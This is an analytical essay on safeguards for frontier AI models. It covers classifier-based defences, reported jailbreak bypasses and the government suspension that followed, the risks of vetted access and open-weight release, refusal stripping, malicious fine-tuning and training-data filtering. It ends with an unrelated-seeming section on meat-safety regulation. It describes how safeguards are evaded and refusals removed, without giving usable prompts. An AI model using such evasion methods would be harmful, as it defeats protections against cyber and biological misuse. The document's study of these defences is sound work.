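*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the design that Anthropic has since built on. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and permissible content, and use it to generate artificial training examples. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. If a disguised request gets past the input classifier, the output classifier may still detect that the answer is harmful. The input classifier also screens for attempts to evade the output classifier. When a new danger appears, researchers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

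In the tests published in January 2025, red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards that works across most harmful requests. A later version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks, refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and required 23.7% more computing. The human red-teaming result and these modest increases therefore come from different versions.

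A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reported a system that used less compute and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Its classifiers evaluate each answer together with the preceding conversation, since text that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Lightweight classifiers check every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Some of the checks are probes of the model's internal activity.

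Checking in two stages can save a lot of computing. If the first check takes 1 unit of computing and the second takes 50, running the second on everything takes 50 units per exchange, while running the first on everything and the second on only the 1% that look suspicious takes an average of 1.5. But the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the pair catches only about 90%. Perez and Sharma's system used a fortieth of the computing of their own baseline, and in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This tests for universal jailbreaks, but an attacker may need an answer to only one question.

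Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also have two stages, but the model's classifiers trigger on a much wider range of requests than Anthropic's earlier ones, which blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. The new classifiers trigger on most requests about biology and chemistry, on cybersecurity work that could serve either attack or defence, and on attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When this happens in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's launch post, these fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions.

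The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. The false-alarm rate is probably not much lower. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, justified blocks would make up at most 2% of fallbacks. The figure can't be compared directly with Perez and Sharma's 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests. If 0.25% of requests caused false alarms, about 5% of 20-request sessions would be affected.

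In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that users lose little because they would realistically have used Opus all the time otherwise. This is convincing for people who use the apps and rarely trigger the filters. It is less so for biologists, whose work mostly goes to Opus anyway, and for developers whose programs call the model directly, because requests that trigger the filters there are blocked by default, with no fallback.

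### One model, two releases

Anthropic had finished an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, by April 2026 but considered it too useful to attackers for general release. The company gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now strong enough.

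Fable 5, the general version, and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Those safeguards have to restrict powerful capabilities. In a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

In another test of the same kind of skill, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 steps on average. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because flagged requests go to Opus. The test supports this conclusion only for users who do not try to evade the classifiers, since none of the runs included such attempts.

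The tests that did include evasion gave mixed results. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their own safeguards. A public competition, which used Opus 4.8 with similar protections, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak and only two successes on particular tasks. But participants could not automate their attacks heavily or go back a step after a block. An outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

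Experts who devised their own attacks did better. AISI found a bypass for single questions within hours. In about two more days it extended the bypass to multi-step tasks, although it could not reliably complete long ones. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that its short test did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others, but the result shows that resistance to known jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

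Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 knowing that skilled people could get past some of its safeguards. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to detect successful attacks and close the gaps before anyone used them widely. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, which reduces those customers' privacy. The plan depends on the company finding or hearing of a bypass before attackers have used it much.

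### The reported bypass and the export-control order

Researchers at Amazon found a bypass within days of the release that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

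At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before providing either model to any other country or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. A person close to the company told The Irish Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

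Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An operator that cannot check a condition of use must either ignore it or close the service, and Anthropic was threatened with penalties if it ignored the condition. It could suspend the models quickly because it controlled access to them. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights.

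Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let named organisations return to Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models (see also Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Restricting access by nationality did not fit the reported problem well, since an American attacker could have used the same bypass. The restriction makes more sense as a way to pressure the company. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune also cites officials who called the controls a last resort. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), people familiar with the events blame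 haste and clashing personalities for the choice of such a crude measure.

Concern about foreign access may also have played a part. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter with it.

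### Whether the bypass justified a withdrawal

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. After further tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model in its comparison, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. If so, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

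Anthropic also argues that the bypass only let through requests in what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error does not let a dangerous one through. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100 for danger and block everything above 30. If routine defensive work scores 40 and an ambiguous request scores 60, a trick that lowers every score by 15 would let the routine work through at 25, but the classifier would still block the ambiguous request at 45. A larger margin makes weak bypasses less effective but also blocks more legitimate work.

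The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers obtained only ordinary results, but not how much further the same method could have gone. Testing that would mean trying the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic states that the method exposed no capability unique to a Mythos-class model, but its post describes no such test. The method's reach matters because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters, so any serious bypass gives some access to the restricted version.

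The government has published even less. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that nearly everything known about it was second-hand, often from people with a stake in the dispute. At least one security researcher who had seen the work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports one official's claim that the company's response to their concerns had triggered the controls. The Decoder reports another complaint, that Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. But oversight under that order was supposed to be voluntary, and a source close to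 Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

Like Anthropic, the government had evidence of a possible danger and acted because it could not quickly rule out something worse. But its action was more disruptive. A small probability of great harm can justify sending under 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Shutting down a product that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people needs a higher probability, or evidence that no narrower measure would work. Based on public information, the case for a complete withdrawal looks weak, though officials may have had information that they have not released.

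Anthropic's broader objection was that withdrawing a model over any narrow bypass would stop nearly all releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass. That seems right, and it leaves open which ones should lead to a withdrawal. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to draft a severity scale that considers:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
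- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, but Anthropic has not published scores for the others. A scale agreed in advance would have given both sides something more specific to argue about. Because the companies drafting the scale sell the products it would be used to judge, the scores would carry more weight if a government or an independent body assigned them.

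### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. Anthropic trained it to block the reported behaviour, so the result, like OpenAI's replay of incidents its monitor was built to catch, confirms that one known gap was fixed. It doesn't measure the share of all bypasses, or of all harmful requests, that the classifier stops.

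The contribution to overall safety could be much smaller. Suppose attackers know 20 equally good techniques and use them equally often. Blocking one of them 99% of the time stops about 5% of the attempts, and it stops almost none if the attackers switch to the other 19. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many techniques exist.

A persistent attacker could still occasionally succeed with the reported technique, but the danger is probably small. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect a long run of blocked attempts.

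The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, provides better support for the safeguards as a whole. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order.

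The repair also made false positives more common in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the newer model because its cyber capabilities had increased, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

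### Vetted access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to vetted users but lets it answer cybersecurity requests freely, whereas Fable 5 is open to anyone but restricted in what it will answer. Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing in April, naming Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and admitting more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

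Until the June order, Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion but largely made the choice itself. Afterwards, the Commerce Secretary decided which organisations could return to Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the Secretary's letter as finding "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. US organisations returned first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining domestic and international partners when the controls ended. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so partners presumably kept the older model.

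The programme has helped defenders. By June, its members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Many members maintain software that others depend on, so their repairs also protect organisations outside the programme. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Still, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 members were no more than one in a thousand of those. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that even CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not have access in April. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had discussed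 access with a few Indian organisations but had not granted it by June.

Those without access could use Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at some of these tasks. Their loss is difficult to measure because, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A small organisation with a long list of unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more. The restriction also helps only for a limited time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

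Vetting also failed on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reports that they succeeded partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence that this affected its core systems.

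The group apparently did little harm, but only because of how it chose to use the model. Checking an organisation's identity and purpose does not secure the accounts and contractors through which others might get in. The risk grows as the programme adds members. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Leaked access to Mythos 5 would also be more serious than leaked access to Fable 5, because Mythos 5 lacks the cyber filters that might stop an intruder. Anthropic's main remaining protection would be its traffic records, which help only if someone notices that the user is unauthorised.

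### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. According to its announcement, the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding before taking this precaution, the paused work could have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

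## Open-weight models and the loss of conditions of use

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it controlled access to them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the weights, run a copy and change it. Publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards discussed so far, so safety depends much more on what the developer learns before release.

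### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls that developers lose when they release a model's weights. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 are separate programs, so anyone running their own copy of a model can leave them out. Vetted access ends with the first public download because there are no accounts to approve or close, and there are no central logs to search for misuse. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies keep working.

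Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which later reached over 3 million downloads a month. It could not have reversed that release in the same way.

The licence can still forbid weapons work, for example, and a court might enforce it against a company that breaks it openly. But the developer can't see a breach on someone else's computer, and couldn't switch off the copy if it found one. A condition of use that the developer once enforced as a restriction becomes a user precaution, which depends on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to restrain.

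Releasing a model's weights also makes repairs voluntary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix works only where the people running the model install it, so a flaw in a popular model can persist in many products built on it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, and they do not oppose openness.

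### How long refusals last

A model's weights carry only the protections that training put there, chiefly a habit of refusing dangerous requests. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models with that habit removed. Their report, also published by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), says the Financial Times stripped the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

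The creator of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and the download count does not measure misuse. The tests show that altered models will answer, but not that their answers are accurate or go beyond what is available in a library.

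Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Google replied that all open models face this problem and that its own go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it considers catastrophically risky unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both responses rely on screening, and neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the refusals would hold.

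Removing safeguards has since become a business. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a Palo Alto start-up launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards on 31 August, the same month Z.AI released the original. Further training can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records might weaken its safeguards without noticing.

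### Screening for a release that cannot be undone

In the earlier calculation, a test that catches half of all hazardous systems, backed by safeguards that prevent about 79% of the harm, left roughly the same residual risk per released system as a test that catches 90% with no safeguards. Once the weights are public, the 79% falls towards zero, so only the better test keeps the risk that low. Harm from an open model also continues after someone discovers the problem. If an operator withdraws a closed model when a serious flaw is found after three months, exposure is limited to those three months. Copies of an open model might stay in use for three years, 12 times as long. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set their pre-release warning levels lower than developers of closed models do.

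The tests also have to measure what the model can do after a capable attacker has retrained it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. That rate is a poor measure of the risk if an attacker can remove the refusals in 10 minutes.

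Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through its own service, watches for unexpected uses and publishes the weights later. Monitored use then becomes part of the screening, much as it did in OpenAI's limited internal trial in the July case. However, monitoring shows how people use the model with its refusals intact, not what they would do after removing them.

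### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the finished model further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch.

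OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities held up. OpenAI then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking-contest puzzles. It compared the results with three open-weight rivals and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss stayed below o3 and close to what attackers could already download, publishing gpt-oss would add little danger.

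In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

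Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they used limited training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with better data and tools, or with those documents, might get further. The cybersecurity failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Better software around the model might partly correct these, and the weights will still be available when someone writes it.

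A worst-case test therefore shows the most that one team achieved with the methods available at the time, which is a lower bound on the worst case. The reassurance also depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the threshold, made weeks after the company had treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology because it could not be sure. Even so, this design is much more informative than a refusal rate, because it tests the model an attacker would use.

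### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A lighter version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that looked harmless on closer reading. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

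The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about threat-related biology when the answer choices were not shown. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

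Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. Filtered models answered well if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool can find such passages itself. Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented models from using these passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably add that a person who can look up the passage gains less from the model.

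Filtering training data also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to help with a crime. In cybersecurity, attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether a filter can separate them. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable model without that reduction.

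Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand steps takes about 10 hours on a single advanced processor and costs around $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the main obstacle, since the harmless research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. The filter is therefore most useful against people who lack data and expertise.

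Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viruses and left other predictions mostly unchanged. Retraining on the removed data restored the lost language-modelling performance and cost $47 to $79 for models of the largest size.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the measured resistance to tampering may not come from the missing knowledge. Filtering alone therefore cannot guarantee that the knowledge will be slow to recover, though it may still be useful. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that when they actively suppressed a topic during training as well as filtering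 it, retraining the model to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much text. They used medical text as a stand-in for hazardous material and a model with only 1 billion parameters. If the same factor applied to a $50 attack, it would cost $1,000, which might deter a curious individual but not an organised group.

### The case for openness

Open weights have some safety benefits. Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its replay tests. Much research on how models work internally also needs direct access to the weights.

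Open weights also help defenders. Project Glasswing reached only a small share of the defenders that Anthropic thought would need such tools, whereas any organisation can use an open model. A power company, for example, can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also mention that open models can be adapted to languages that large developers neglect, and that they could make power less concentrated in a few companies.

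Attackers, however, get the same model on the same day. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how fast they can repair the flaws the model finds, and according to Anthropic, repair was already the bottleneck. The balance looks worse for defenders in biology, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software.

Tse and colleagues leave a model's own loss-of-control risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse. The July case gives some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI's main protection against its persistent model was to suspend access, which it could not have done with published weights.

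Supporters of open release also argue that a new model should be judged by its added risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. They say withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already available. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning after finding that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of their biology tests.

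The argument is sound for a single release that trails the best open models. It is weaker as a rule for everyone, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new open model raises the best available capability by 3%, each increase looks unimportant, but ten of them compound to 34%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to weigh absolute risk too. A developer whose model would be the most capable open model can't use the argument at all. It can say that rivals will catch up within months, but defenders may be able to use those months to prepare.

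### Controls further along

Hosting services and sites that distribute models still have some control over how open models are used. The largest open models need costly computers, so many people will use them through a hosting service, which can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Distribution sites can take down altered copies. These measures make misuse less convenient, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The sites also have their own policies. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code with educational value even if attackers could misuse it.

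Suppliers of dangerous materials can intervene even later. A company that makes DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and a chemical supplier can question an unusual purchase. These checks don't depend on which model the buyer used or whether it refused to help, so they can still work when the model's safeguards fail. They don't help against fraud or abusive images, which require no such materials. For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is repairing vulnerable software faster. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in such protections because they think even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level.

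## Cooking instructions for raw meat and poultry

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether its safeguards stay on. The safety of raw meat similarly depends on the cook, because inspectors cannot certify it free of bacteria. But cooks want the safeguard to work, and some people who run models may not. US regulators have relied on cooks for decades, except where ordinary cooking did not protect people.

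### What sampling can establish

A laboratory test uses up the meat it examines, so an inspector can test only a sample of each lot. If a fraction *f* of the units carry bacteria, and the inspector takes *n* independent samples with a test that never misses, the probability of at least one positive is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Testing 60 samples has about a 45% chance of detecting contamination if 1% of the packs are contaminated (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and about a 6% chance if 0.1% are. A batch of 10,000 packs with ten contaminated ones would pass about 94 times in 100. An inspector would need about 3,000 samples, nearly a third of the batch, for a 95% chance of detecting the contamination.

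When only 0.1% of a lot is contaminated, a clean result is very weak evidence that the lot is uncontaminated. If half of all lots had 0.1% contamination and the other half had none, 60 negative samples would lower the probability that a lot was contaminated from 50% to about 48.5%.

Real tests also miss bacteria that are present. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that inspects meat and poultry, gives several examples in its regulatory notice *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024). In one, Wu and colleagues found Salmonella in 2.3% of chicken skin samples when they rinsed the skin and in 20.7% when they mixed it vigorously, which loosens bacteria trapped in folds and follicles. If a rinse finds only one contaminated unit in nine, the 45% chance above falls to about 6%.

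Contamination also increases later in processing. In FSIS's 2022 sampling, 4.14% of chicken carcasses tested positive for Salmonella, compared with 7.62% of legs, breasts and wings, and 24.2% of ground and similar chicken. Cutting releases bacteria from the skin, and grinding spreads them through the batch. A clean carcass is therefore weak evidence that the ground chicken made from it is clean.

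Salmonella is easy to find at a rate of 24%, but rejecting every positive lot would remove much of the ground chicken from sale. Regulators therefore had a practical reason to rely on cooks to kill the bacteria.

### Leaving Salmonella to the cook

US law forbids the sale of "adulterated" meat and poultry and sets two standards for harmful substances. If someone has added the substance, the product is adulterated when the substance "may render" it injurious to health. If the substance occurs naturally, the product is adulterated only when the amount present "ordinarily" makes it injurious. Under the second standard, how people usually cook matters, because they ordinarily cook raw chicken before eating it.

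The leading case on this reliance is *American Public Health Association et al., Appellants, v. Earl Butz* (1974), usually called *Butz*, from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The association argued that Butz, then Secretary of Agriculture, was wrongly refusing to put handling and cooking instructions on inspected meat and poultry. The court sided with the Secretary, reasoning that Congress had not required inspectors to look for bacteria with microscopes, that consumers knew raw meat was not sterile, and that their usual cooking did not ordinarily lead to Salmonella poisoning. In its view, the Secretary could reasonably conclude that educating consumers was better than warning labels.

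The court let the department rely on cooks without requiring it to tell them anything on the package. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in 1975, Judge Leventhal voted with the majority but said this troubled him. Shoppers saw only the words "Inspected and passed", and some of the health problems were not generally known. A cook who thinks the mark means the meat is free of dangerous bacteria may be less careful than one who sees no mark.

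Officials later cited *Butz* as a reason they could not act against Salmonella in raw meat. *USDA Salmonella and the Cowardly Lion*, a 2015 opinion piece in Food Safety News, replies that no court had barred the department from acting. That reading is fair, because the court upheld a decision not to require labels. It did not rule that the department could never treat Salmonella as an adulterant, whatever the evidence about cooking.

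### Why ground beef became an exception

In January 1993, hundreds of people in Washington State, many of them children, were in hospital after eating undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain. Four children died, according to the Dallas Observer's *Slaughterhouse Jive*. The cause was *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of a common gut bacterium. This strain can make the kidneys fail.

USDA first responded by requiring safe-handling and cooking instructions on raw meat and poultry, the kind of label it had resisted in *Butz*. Grocery trade groups sued, and Judge James Nowlin blocked the requirement in October 1993 in *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. United States Department of Agriculture* because the department had skipped the usual public comment period. The department brought the labels back in 1994 after following the full procedure. They warn that the product may contain bacteria and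 advise people to refrigerate it, keep it away from other foods and cook it thoroughly.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ground Meat Instructions Law Overturned* describes a mother who blamed herself for her daughter's death from an *E. coli* infection because she had thawed frozen ground beef on the kitchen counter for three hours. This is an ordinary mistake that can be fatal, and a label might have prevented it.

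On 29 September 1994 Michael Taylor, then acting head of food safety at USDA, announced that the department would treat raw ground beef containing O157:H7 as adulterated. Marler's *My Favorite Case* describes the accompanying programme, in which FSIS would test 5,000 samples from plants and shops. That was too few to certify the national supply. If 0.1% of the ground beef carried the strain, FSIS would expect about five positives. But meat that tested positive would be illegal to sell, which gave companies a reason to look for the strain themselves.

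The industry objected that USDA had exceeded its powers and again avoided proper rule-making. Meatingplace's *Ground Beef Test to Have Day in Court* quotes the head of a regional meat association calling the policy "purely a public relations move". The same judge who had blocked the labels heard the case, but this time he ruled for the department, in *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 1994).

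Nowlin based the reasoning on how people usually cook ground beef. Many Americans consider a hamburger properly cooked when it is still rare or medium inside, and O157:H7 can survive in the middle of such a hamburger. On a steak, bacteria sit mostly on the surface, where searing kills them, but grinding carries them into the centre. A person could therefore cook ground beef in a normal way and still die from eating it, so the usual argument about Salmonella, that ordinary cooking makes the food safe, did not apply to O157:H7.

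The difference between E. coli O157:H7 and Salmonella therefore lies less in their resistance to heat than in how people cook the food. Thorough cooking kills both, and most people cook chicken through because they don't want to eat it pink. Treating the two bacteria differently is harder to defend in ground beef, since Salmonella can survive in a rare hamburger too. Regulators could cite the severity of O157:H7 and the small dose that causes illness, although small doses of Salmonella can also cause illness. FSIS acknowledged this in 2024, citing seven outbreak papers that reported infectious doses of ten organisms or fewer.

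FSIS later extended the O157:H7 policy to whole cuts that a plant intends to grind or otherwise process into non-intact products. In 2011 it added six related groups of *E. coli*. It did not extend the policy to Salmonella.

### Controlling the process

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a third option besides testing the finished product and instructing the cook. A plant lists the hazards that could arise at each step of production and identifies the steps where it can prevent or reduce them, called critical control points. It sets a measurable limit for each point, such as a temperature, and monitors whether the limit is met. When a reading falls outside the limit, staff hold the affected product and correct the fault. The plant must show that its plan works, and FSIS requires it to reassess the plan at least once a year. According to LSU Law's *Supreme Beef Processors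 v DOA*, USDA introduced HACCP to replace the traditional visual inspection of meat.

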